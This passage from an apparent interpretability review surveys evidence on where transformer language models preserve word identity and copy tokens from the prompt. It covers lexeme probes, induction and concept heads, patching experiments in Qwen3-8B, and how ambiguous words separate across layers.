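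$$H = -\sum_i \mu_i \log \mu_i$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the token vectors, scaled to sum to 1. If all the vectors point the same way, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. Entropy fell into the middle layers and rose again towards the output, with the dip at the low point and the start of the rise. Earlier work by Oscar Skean and colleagues had associated these compressed layers with the best representations. But a similar dip also appeared with full attention, where entropy stayed roughly constant, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

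### Lexical identity in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a larger survey, suggests that the dip is common in newer models but not universal. It probed 25 models for a word's lexeme, which is its base form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Subramani is also an author of the study of triplets, so the two studies are not fully independent. The table shows the percentage of English lexemes that a linear probe identified at five relative depths.

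| Model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
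| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Lexeme accuracy in Gemma, OLMo and Qwen dips at half depth, partly recovers and declines again at the end, as in the token-identity probe. In GPT-2 and Pythia it declines steadily, as it did in the next-word model from 2019. It also declines steadily in BERT, unlike in the small masked-word model that Voita and colleagues trained, which recovered near the top. Llama loses a few points early and then hardly changes until the end. Linear probes for inflection score about 90 per cent or more at all five depths in all of these models. Comparing the lexeme and inflection scores is not entirely fair, because there are thousands of lexemes and only a handful of inflections.

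To check whether their probes were merely memorising, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. For lexemes, accuracy on the real task was only slightly higher than on this control. They conclude that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface form and is weak evidence that the model represents lexemes abstractly.

This weakness is useful for studying quotation, because a probe can learn a random label for "walked" only by recognising "walked", so the control tests string identity. Subtracting the published margins gives control scores for Gemma 2 2B of about 91, 69, 56, 63 and 60 per cent at the five depths, so the dip also appears for exact strings. For Llama, the same calculation gives 87, 66, 65, 68 and 63 per cent. These scores fall sharply early on and then change very little.

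The survey also helps to rule out the possibility that the dip occurs because nearly all the variation collapses onto a few directions. This collapse happens in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where a few coordinates grow very large, reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. But GPT-2 and Pythia have no dip at half depth, and the dip also appears in Gemma and OLMo, where the variation doesn't collapse. Extreme coordinates could still distort cosine similarities in the models that have them.

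Lexemes were much easier to read from the residual stream than from the output of the attention heads alone. In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 60 to 90 per cent for the residual stream and 20 to 40 per cent for the attention output. This would be expected if the residual stream carries the original embedding upwards while attention mostly adds context. Training seems to weaken the trace of that embedding, since early checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia gave higher lexeme accuracy than later ones.

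### How much of a hidden state belongs to the word

Probe accuracy cannot show how large a part of the vector depends on the word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, estimated this for six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They chose words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and averaged the hidden states of each word $i$ in each class $c$ over many contexts. They then split each average into four parts:

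$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The first part, $\mu$, is the overall mean. The item part $\alpha(i)$ is what "walk" has in common across both uses, and the class part $\beta(c)$ is what all the verbs, or all the nouns, have in common. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. They estimated each part on two separate halves of the data and kept only what was consistent across both, to avoid counting noise.

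In the last layer, the word accounted for 19 to 38 per cent of the variation between individual hidden states, the class for 1 to 3 per cent, and the interaction for 2 to 8 per cent. The remaining 56 to 72 per cent was specific to the context. This gives both sides some support, because the word explains a large share of the variation but context explains more.

The word's share also shrank with model size. For words that can be nouns or verbs, it fell from 36 to 26 per cent between the smallest and largest models of one family, and from 22 to 19 in the other. Whether it keeps falling in models with many billions of parameters is unknown.

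The interaction was almost absent at layer 0 and grew with depth. Deeper layers therefore represent "walk" somewhat differently depending on its use, and adding a fixed "verb" vector to a fixed "walk" vector could not reproduce this difference. So two occurrences of a word may become less alike even though both still contain plenty of information about which word it is.

### Hard to decode but easy to match

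Token identity is hardest to read around the middle of the network, and shared words mislead similarity scores most at about the same depth. These findings are compatible because a probe has to identify the word, whereas a similarity score only has to reflect that two inputs were alike. Similarly, identical files have identical checksums, so comparing two checksums reveals a match, even though nobody can read a file's contents from its checksum.

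Suppose a layer computes a hidden state $h = f(t, c)$ from a token $t$ and its context $c$. If two occurrences have the same token and nearly the same context, their hidden states will be close for almost any well-behaved $f$. A linear probe has a much stricter requirement, because a single matrix must recover $t$ across all contexts. It fails if the layer mixes token and context in a complicated way. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are re-encoding their input and plan to study these layers with nonlinear methods. In the survey by Li and Subramani, nonlinear probes recovered lexemes slightly better at most depths, although part of that gain seems to come from memorisation.

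Averaging strengthens the effect. The two motorcycle captions differ in one word out of eight, so if the hidden states of the other seven words stayed the same, the distance between the averages would be only an eighth of the distance between the hidden states of "inside" and "outside". The words after "inside" can pick up some of the difference through attention, but the distractor still starts with a large advantage over a paraphrase that rearranges the whole sentence. The shared words can therefore decide the comparison even if each one leaves only a weak trace.

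### Similar sentences and repeated strings

Defenders of the first view have a good reply to much of this. The triplets compare whole sentences, and a layer fails when it puts two sentences with the same words close together, which would count as a success for exact matching. None of the triplets involves identifying which of two identical strings an answer refers to.

When the strings are identical, a persistent word component need not get in the way. Suppose that the answer's "Paris" has the hidden state $w + c_a$ and the two occurrences in the document have $w + c_1$ and $w + c_2$, where $w$ depends on the word and the other terms on context. If the two candidates have about the same length, their ranking depends on the difference between their dot products with the answer:

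$$(w + c_a)\cdot(w + c_1) - (w + c_a)\cdot(w + c_2) = (w + c_a)\cdot(c_1 - c_2)$$

The term $w \cdot w$, which makes both candidates resemble the answer, has dropped out. If $w$ is roughly perpendicular to the difference between the contexts, the choice depends only on context. A layer could therefore represent the word strongly and still pick the right occurrence, which would fit the attribution curves for repeated strings. The interaction that Houghton and colleagues measured shows that this additive account is only approximate.

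The reply works less well for the other half of the first view. If string information survives into late layers, early layers are at most better than late ones at exact matching, since a late layer could still match many strings. Persistent wording would also cause trouble when an answer paraphrases its source and another passage uses the answer's words. The triplets imitate that situation quite closely, and tracing verbatim spans better than chance does not show that any layer can handle it.

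The mid-depth dip is harder to reconcile with the first view. Phukan and colleagues found that Llama-70b and Mistral-7b were best at telling repeated strings apart in their middle layers, while Rizwan and colleagues found the middle layers of other models poor at both wording and meaning. The models may differ, as Llama and Gemma do in the survey of lexemes. A hidden state may also be able to identify the passage it comes from without representing a sentence's meaning well enough to recognise a paraphrase. Running the triplets and the repeated strings through the same model would show which explanation is right, but neither group did this.

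## The case that later layers do the copying

The attribution curves and the sentence triplets both compare hidden states of text that already exists, so they provide little evidence about which layers produce a copied token. On the third view, finding where copying happens requires changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes. Experiments of this kind mostly point to later layers, although those layers depend on much earlier ones.

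### How an induction head copies

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer attention-only models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks its development during training in 34 models. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose each word below is one token, and the model has to predict the eighth.

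| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Lamar | County | is | in | Texas | . | Lamar |
| Record of the previous token | – | Lamar | County | is | in | Texas | . |

The first head, in an earlier layer, is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends one place back and adds information about the previous token to the current hidden state. This produces the bottom row of the table, where position 2 contains both its own token, "County", and a record that "Lamar" came before it.

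The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head itself. At position 7 it computes a query from "Lamar" and compares it with the records, not with the tokens themselves. If one leaves out everything else in the hidden states, its score for position $j$ is

$$s_{7,j} = e(t_7)^{\top}\, W\, e(t_{j-1})$$

where $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $W$ is a learned matrix that gives identical tokens a high score. Only position 2 has a record of "Lamar", so most of the attention goes there. The head then reads that position's own token and adds a vector to position 7 that raises the logit for "County". None of this depends on which words are involved, so Olsson and colleagues could define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens.

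The circuit does match tokens exactly, but a search by cosine similarity would not find the match. At layer 0 of a rotary model, the vector at position 7 is identical to the one at position 1, while the induction head attends to position 2. The head matches the token at position 7 with one component of the vector at position 2, so the full vectors at those two positions can be quite dissimilar even if the head works perfectly.

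The induction head uses a record that another head has already written, so it has to be in a later layer than that head. In the small model of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, just as the model learned the task. But this constraint only sets the order of the two heads, so it would allow a model with 36 layers to do all its copying in the first two.

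### Token heads and concept heads

An induction head copies one token at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* whether models can also copy a whole word or name at once. They scored every attention head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b for both kinds of copying.

Both scores come from activation patching. The intact prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by a target string, then a line break, then the same random tokens again, so the model can predict the target by copying it. The corrupted prompt has different tokens in its first half, which leaves nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt, inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt, and measured how much more likely a chosen token $t_d$ of the target became:

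$$S(l,h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\Big(P_{\text{patched}}(t_d) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(t_d)\Big)$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ the head and $D$ the set of target strings. For the token-copying score, the targets are random strings and $t_d$ is the first token, which immediately follows the patched position. For the concept-copying score, the targets are names and phrases of several tokens, and $t_d$ is the second token.

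The word "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", shows why the second token matters. The patch is applied just before "w", the prompt then supplies "w", and the score measures whether "ax" has become more likely. A head that moves only the next token would make "w" more likely but not "ax", so a head with a high score probably carries information about the whole word. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token of a random string, but the largest such effect was at most a third as large as for real names.

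The two scores mostly identified different heads. The top 16 concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while the top 16 token heads were scattered and more likely to be in late layers. But the ranges overlap considerably. In OLMo-2-7b, which has 32 layers, the top four concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and three of the top four token heads are in layers 9, 18 and 21.

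Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". It makes sense for concept heads to attend to the last piece, because a left-to-right model hasn't processed the whole word until then.

Single heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b, in layer 14, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, and the next strongest head raised it by about a tenth as much. The ablations, which disable many heads together, are therefore better evidence that the heads matter.

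### What fails without each kind of head

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that translated, changed or repeated them. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages and checked whether the models could still complete the second list. In Llama-2-7b, the results separated clearly.

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
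|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The last row is the most relevant to quotation. The model can copy ordinary words token by token or as whole words, so it can still copy them after either ablation. Random strings have no meaning to transfer, so only the token heads can copy them.

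With 32 token heads ablated, models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to copy. When Llama-2-7b had to repeat a sentence, it kept the meaning but dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed the word order. Llama-3-8b had to repeat a short Python loop but wrote an equivalent list comprehension. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". They chose to ablate 32 heads because this caused paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. They give examples rather than a rate, so it is unclear how often the models paraphrase.

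Feucht and colleagues also tested what information the concept heads carry. They ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian, then patched the outputs of the model's concept heads into its run on a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. The heads had evidently transferred the word's meaning without its spelling or language.

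The separation is weaker in OLMo-2-7b, where ablating concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia-6.9b, where ablating token heads also harmed translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less data than the other three models. Even in Llama-2-7b, the contrast shrinks for single-token words. A head count in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) is still consistent with two copying routes.

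The distinction between concept heads and token heads also matters to the dispute about similarity. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) used the weights of each kind of head to extract different parts of the same hidden state. Analogies between countries and capitals worked better in the part that concept heads read than in the raw vector, while changes of form such as "quick" to "quickly" worked well in the part that token heads read. Cosine similarity over the whole vector combines these parts, so it could be high or low for reasons that don't affect the heads that do the copying.

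### Do the copying heads really come late?

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) place induction heads earlier. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They repeated a string of 50 random tokens and scored each head by how much attention each token in the second half paid to the token that followed its first occurrence. The top 2 per cent of heads by this score were mostly in early-middle layers.

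Feucht and colleagues also used two of the models, Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, so the disagreement probably comes from the scores. Attention weights show where a head reads from, while patching shows whether the result affects the output. A head near the top of the network can act on the logits almost directly. An early head's contribution has to pass through many more layers, some of which may cancel it or make no use of it. Patching would then give late heads higher scores even if the reading had started much earlier. In Llama 2 7B, the token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with an attention score similar to Yin and Steinhardt's, so the two scores can rank heads quite differently.

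Some of the work can also move out of these heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying from the prompt. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, although the rest of the network had only 4 induction heads for sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. A standard transformer learns the depth at which it copies, and different models may well learn different depths.

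### Copying a name in Qwen3-8B

Repeated strings are unusual prompts. The task in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* is closer to quotation because the model has to answer a question. The paper puts the names of 100 famous people into five templates. One template introduces Einstein as the speaker's friend and then asks for the friend's name. Half of the names are single tokens in Qwen3-8B, and the other half are pairs such as "Emily Dickinson".

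A plain induction head would not be enough for most of these prompts. The last token is the colon after "Answer", and in four of the five templates no earlier colon comes directly before the name. The model has to use the question to work out which word to copy.

The paper classifies each output as the exact name, another name for the same person, a wrong name, no name or malformed text. Answering "Albert" for "Einstein" counts as a *general* success but not an *exact* one.

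The first intervention, which the paper calls genie-in-a-bottle, lets the model read the name only within a window of consecutive layers. It takes three runs:

1. The model processes the prompt with the real name up to the start of the window, and the experimenters save the hidden state at the name's position.
2. They insert this state into a prompt with a different word in the name's place, let the layers in the window process it, and save the hidden state at the last position.
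3. They insert that second state at the last position of a fresh run without the name, just after the window, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

If the answer is right, the layers in the window must have brought the name to the last position. The other prompt tokens cannot attend to the name at all, so it cannot leak through them.

Windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers in the first half of the 36-layer network gave a general success rate of zero. The rate rose steeply around layer 20, at a relative depth of 0.56. For windows of 8 and 10 layers, it dropped sharply around layer 24 and partly recovered towards the end of the network. For windows of 12 layers, it was highest near the end. The best success rate came closer to 100% as window length increased.

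The second intervention, attention lobotomy, does the reverse of the first. The model runs normally, except that attention to the name is set to zero within a window of 8 layers. The other attention weights keep their values instead of increasing to compensate, so any failure should come from the missing name and not from extra attention to something else. Cutting access in the first half of the layers caused few or no failures. Cuts did the most damage just past the midpoint and at the end, but almost none around layer 24 in four of the five templates.

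The paper concludes that two groups of layers in the second half are necessary and sufficient. This is slightly too strong, because a 12-layer window near the end succeeds without the group around layer 20, so that group isn't strictly necessary in that set-up. Losing either group does harm the otherwise normal model, though. It is also impressive that the two interventions agree about the first half, since one adds access to the name and the other removes it.

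The early windows fail completely, perhaps because the last position has to take in the question before it can fetch anything. A name it picked up in layer 5 might also be lost before the output, since nothing at that stage marks it as the answer. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

No early window in Qwen3-8B achieved general success, even though an answer that conveyed only who the person was would have counted. That result is harder to reconcile with the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found, many of which were in the first half of their models. The models differ, however, and so do the tasks, because a repeated list, unlike a question, gives the model an earlier pattern to follow.

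### What the early layers contribute

In another experiment, the last position could still attend to everything, but the other prompt tokens could not attend to the name. The model then had difficulty copying the name exactly, and almost half the time it gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". This resembles the paraphrases of models without token heads, which also kept the meaning but not the wording. The category is rather strict, since it counts "J. R. R. Tolkien" as an inexact answer for "Tolkien" even though it contains the requested word.

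It also means the window experiments are weaker evidence about verbatim copying than they seem. They prevented the other tokens from attending to the name throughout, which makes exact copying fail, and inexact names counted as successes. The late layers can evidently retrieve the person on their own, but they often need help to retrieve the exact name.

In two of the templates, many answers were simply wrong. One of these templates lists a person's name among "apple", "mouse" and "flute", and the model has to say which item is a person. When the other tokens could not attend to "Nobel", the model answered "Mouse". Its late layers attended much less to the name than they normally do. Restoring that attention to its normal values made almost all the answers either exact or another name for the right person.

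For these two templates, the experimenters then restored the other tokens' access to the name in just two layers at a time: 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. Each pair substantially improved exact copying. Layers 5 and 6 helped most, and clearly improved it in both templates. So layers at a relative depth of about 0.15 can write something that determines whether layers beyond the midpoint will copy correctly. The induction circuit is similar: an early head writes a record that a later head uses.

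In ordinary prompts, tokens other than the name apparently guide attention towards it without holding a copy of it. When the last position could attend to these tokens but not to the name, almost every answer was wrong. Adding a description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" led to more correct answers, while adding "a human" or a description of someone else hardly helped.

Early layers also mattered in a variant of the window experiment with 10-layer windows, in which layers outside the window could attend to the name's position, but it held a different name. Success generally increased, especially for deep windows, although the competing name might have been expected to reduce it. The paper takes this to mean that early attention to the right position makes it easier for late layers to read from it, whatever word is there.

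These results suggest that early layers do contribute to exact copying, but not in the way Phukan and colleagues' curves might suggest. The early layers help prepare the prompt for later reading, and no experiment here tests whether they do so by comparing identical strings. Layers 5 and 6 may not be special. Only three pairs were tested and all of them helped, so any layer may work as long as the information arrives before the copying starts.

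All of this evidence comes from one model and from prompts of two or three short sentences. The name appears only once in each template, so the model never has to choose between two occurrences of the same string, or between two people, as GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit does. The window experiments used only single-token names. They also excluded examples in which blocking the other tokens' access to the name by itself produced a wrong or malformed answer, which reduced the templates from five to four. The people are also famous, so Qwen3-8B can draw on what it learned about them in training, for example to answer "George" for Orwell. Random strings or invented names in a long document would be a much harder test.

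### Recalling a phrase is not copying it

Some older evidence seems to favour early layers. An informal experiment with GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, used about 40 prompts to compare memorised strings such as ".co.uk" with facts such as the capital of Wales. It added noise to one token's embedding, then restored clean hidden states one at a time to see which made the right completion likely again. For strings such as web addresses and the digits of pi, the relevant information reached the final position at around layers 7 to 13. For well-known English phrases it arrived at around layers 15 to 22, and for facts at around layers 25 to 35.

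The gap is large, but there are too few prompts to show what causes it. Memorised strings are easier for the model than facts, which could make the answer appear earlier regardless of how it is stored.

Even if the order is right, it is weak evidence about quotation. The token "uk" that completes ".co." is not in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights, with no source to find and no repeated string to match. When the model copies, the token is in the prompt, and the model may never have seen the string in training. Copying also moves the answer itself to the final position, while recall moves a cue that the weights can turn into an answer.

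The contrast between phrases and facts may not be general either. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, applied the logit lens to every layer of two GPT-2 models and two BERT models as they completed idioms such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". When a model had memorized the idiom, the last word first rose to the top of the ranking with a low probability, which then grew quickly in the upper layers. Recall of facts went through the same two phases. In GPT-2 large, the first phase lasted until layer 20 of 36, so even recall did not finish early. Disabling feed-forward neurons in early layers harmed the recall of idioms, while doing so in upper layers had no effect.

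Studies of longer passages disagree about which layers matter most. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained image-recognition networks to classify the attention patterns of Pythia models that were reproducing 32 tokens of training text. For passages the model had to recall, the final layers were the most distinctive. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how Pythia models learned such passages and found the lower layers most involved. They removed the memorised text from the final model by altering a small set of parameters, mostly in those layers. The lower layers may store most of the passage while the upper ones turn it into output, but neither study tested this.

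Dentan and colleagues also have a result on copying from the prompt. They treat passages separately if the model can guess most of the continuation, for example because the text repeats itself. In Pythia 12B, the attention patterns that identified these passages were strongest at layer 6 of 36, where they included links between repeated stretches of text. That is much earlier than the name copying in Qwen3-8B and closer to Yin and Steinhardt's induction heads. Like Yin and Steinhardt's score, this result is based on attention patterns. Dentan and colleagues did not ablate the layers to see whether the output depended on them.

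The fairest comparison of copying and recall uses the same prompt for both. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), the prompt contains a false statement about a familiar subject, and the model has to complete the statement again. It can copy the false answer or recall the true one. In GPT-2 small, both answers gained strength at the last position mainly in later layers, and the false one began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), found almost no competition in layers 0 to 4 of the same model and strong competition from layer 5 onwards. The most active heads all attended to the false answer in the prompt, and those that favoured the true answer did so by lowering the false one's logit. Copying and recall happened in the same layers, with no sign that recall had finished first. However, GPT-2 small has only 12 layers,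 so its "late" layers begin at a relative depth of about 0.42. At that depth, the windows in Qwen3-8B could not yet retrieve a name.

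## Where the meanings of an ambiguous word come apart

The copying experiments in Qwen3-8B did not test disambiguation. A word with two meanings tests it more cleanly than the repeated strings that Phukan and colleagues used. Like "Paris", "bank" has the same hidden state at layer 0 of a rotary model whether it means the side of a river or a place to deposit money, and only context can separate the two meanings.

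Choosing a word's meaning differs slightly from choosing one of its occurrences, since a document can use "bank" twice in the same sense. But both require the word's representation to include information from its context, so the layers where meanings separate should give some indication of where a model could tell occurrences apart.

### Distances and predictions in three models

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) follows ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). Some of the words were homonyms, which have unrelated meanings, like "bank", and others were polysemes, which have related meanings, like "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted sentences using these words, and the researchers edited them.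 They kept only pairs of sentences that led a model to clearly different predictions, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs per model.

At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. They also applied the logit lens to both states and compared the resulting next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

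$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is zero if the two distributions are identical. It becomes large if tokens that are likely under $P$ are very unlikely under $Q$.

The third measurement used activation patching. The researchers took the word's hidden state in sentence A, inserted it at the same layer and position in the run on sentence B, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those for A. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences, so only 66 to 86 homonym pairs were suitable. The table gives the results for homonyms, and those for polysemes were almost identical.

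| Measurement | Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| KL divergence | GPT-2 Small | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| KL divergence, as a rank from 0 to 1 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Top-ten overlap after patching A into B | GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
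| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

In all three models, the two meanings are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back toward each other, while the predictions continue to diverge. In Qwen, the distance rises again in the last layer. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers keep the distinction in a form that barely affects cosine similarity. They suggest considering middle layers when comparing words by cosine.

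### How vectors can converge while predictions diverge

There is no contradiction in this, because cosine distance ignores the length of a vector and the softmax that turns logits into probabilities does not. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, and the two contexts gave the logits $(a, 0)$ and $(0, a)$. The angle between these vectors is 90 degrees for any positive $a$. The KL divergence is

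$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = a\,\tanh(a/2)$$

which is 0.46 for $a = 1$ and 4.93 for $a = 5$. Making the vectors five times longer multiplies the divergence by more than ten without changing the angle at all.

Both occurrences of "bank" are nouns, so the model has to predict words that can follow a noun in both cases, and much of the two late hidden states may be the same. A small difference between them can still change the prediction if it lies in a direction that strongly affects the unembedding matrix's output.

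The first of these effects may account for some of the rise in KL divergence. A model normalises its last hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, but the method Scott and colleagues describe goes straight from hidden state to unembedding. If they left out the normalisation, longer vectors in later layers would produce more extreme probabilities, and the divergence would grow even if the contexts were no better separated. The averages above 16 in GPT-2 suggest this happened, because they require predictions that barely overlap, which seems unlikely when many different words can follow "bank". The choice of sentence pairs also favours a large divergence at the final layer, since pairs were included only if they led to different predictions.

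### What the patching and the controls establish

The near-complete overlap from patching late layers is less informative than it looks, because it follows largely from the architecture. After the last layer, the prediction at a position depends only on the hidden state at that position, so replacing that state also replaces the prediction, whatever the state represents.

Llama's two hidden states are as far apart in the early layers as in the late ones, with a median distance of 0.48 in both, but swapping them early has little effect on the prediction. The overlap of 0.28 may even mean no effect, because the pairs could share up to 40 per cent of their top ten tokens before the swap. After an early swap, the later layers can still attend to the original sentence and presumably restore its meaning. By the middle layers, a swap carries over most of the prediction. The large early difference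 in Llama therefore does not yet determine which meaning the model uses.

How much of the distance reflects meaning is also unclear. One pair in the distance experiment is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The words up to "pen" are identical, so a left-to-right model must compute the same hidden state for "pen" in both, at every layer. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so "river" can't affect the distance between this "bank" and one in another sentence. The sentences for the patching experiment mostly avoid this problem, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

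Scott and colleagues ran a control for word order in Llama, comparing the same word in pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.113 in the early layers, 0.223 in the middle and 0.190 in the late ones. These are well below the values for homonyms, so position alone can't explain the homonym distances. But the control distances also peak in the middle layers and then fall, although nothing in these sentences is ambiguous, so the rise and fall may occur in Llama with any difference in context. The homonym medians exceed the control medians most in the early layers, by 0.37, compared with 0.32 in the middle and 0.29 in the late layers.

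Even this excess may not come from meaning, because the control sentences contain the same words in a different order, while the homonym sentences contain different words. A better control would put an unambiguous word into two unrelated sentences.

The narrow cone of hidden states is another possible cause of the late convergence. Scott and colleagues used raw cosine distances, without subtracting the typical distance between unrelated words. They argue that this doesn't matter because other studies found decoder-only models most anisotropic in the middle layers, which should make the middle peak look smaller than it is. But in the 2019 measurements of GPT-2, random words were most similar in the last layer, so the cone could explain some of that model's late decline.

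Scott and colleagues' ablation experiment gives no clear answer about depth. They set a layer's activations to zero and measured how much of the separation remained in the layers above. In GPT-2 and Qwen, ablating an early layer removed nearly all of it, and ablating a late one removed 4 to 11 per cent. In Llama, ablating any single layer reduced the average distance by less than 15 per cent, but removed 95 to 100 per cent of the difference in predictions. They found no architectural reason for this. Qwen behaves like GPT-2, although it shares most of its design with Llama.

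### Does the choice of distance explain the disagreement?

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report that an ambiguous word's vectors in two different contexts keep moving apart until the last layer. They put 15 ambiguous words into two contexts each and measured the Euclidean distance between the two vectors in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The distance began to grow at a relative depth of 0.21 to 0.23 and reached 4.9 to 5.6 times its initial value by the last layer. It barely changed for unambiguous controls.

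Scott and colleagues used cosine distance, so the obvious suspicion is that the two measures behave differently. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the measures are related by

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = \big(\lVert u\rVert-\lVert v\rVert\big)^2 + 2\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(u,v)\big)$$

If both vectors have length 1, the first term disappears and the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos(u,v))}$, so it increases with the cosine distance. Converting the averages for GPT-2 this way gives roughly 0.37 in the early layers, 0.66 in the middle and 0.58 in the late ones, so the late decline remains.

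If the vectors keep their original lengths, the Euclidean distance would stop falling if GPT-2's late hidden states were only about 13 per cent longer than the middle ones. Growth of that size is quite plausible, because every layer adds to the running sum.

However, Pandey and colleagues seem to have used vectors of length 1, since they give the GPT-2 distances in "normalized space". Their final value of 0.67 would then correspond to a cosine distance of 0.22, close to what Scott and colleagues found in the middle layers, and the choice of distance would explain almost nothing.

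A more likely reason is that the two groups measured different vectors. Pandey and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt, so their vectors include "river" and "savings" as well as "bank", and even words that come after it. Their ratios confirm that they didn't use the ambiguous word alone. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 are rotary models, so the distance between two occurrences of the same word would start at zero, and dividing by zero can't give a finite ratio. The study therefore tracks the distance between two sentences, which might well keep growing after the vectors for their shared word have begun to reconverge.

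There are also reasons to be cautious about the reported numbers. In GPT-2, growth from 0.11 to 0.67 is a factor of 6.1, but the reported factor is 5.6. According to the text, the distance starts growing at about layer 5, which would be 42 per cent of the way through a 12-layer model, but the summary table gives 22 per cent. The caption of the separation plot includes the phrase "mock data". These results are therefore not a good basis for rejecting the late decline that Scott and colleagues found in GPT-2 using more than ten times as many words.

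### Evidence that early layers do better

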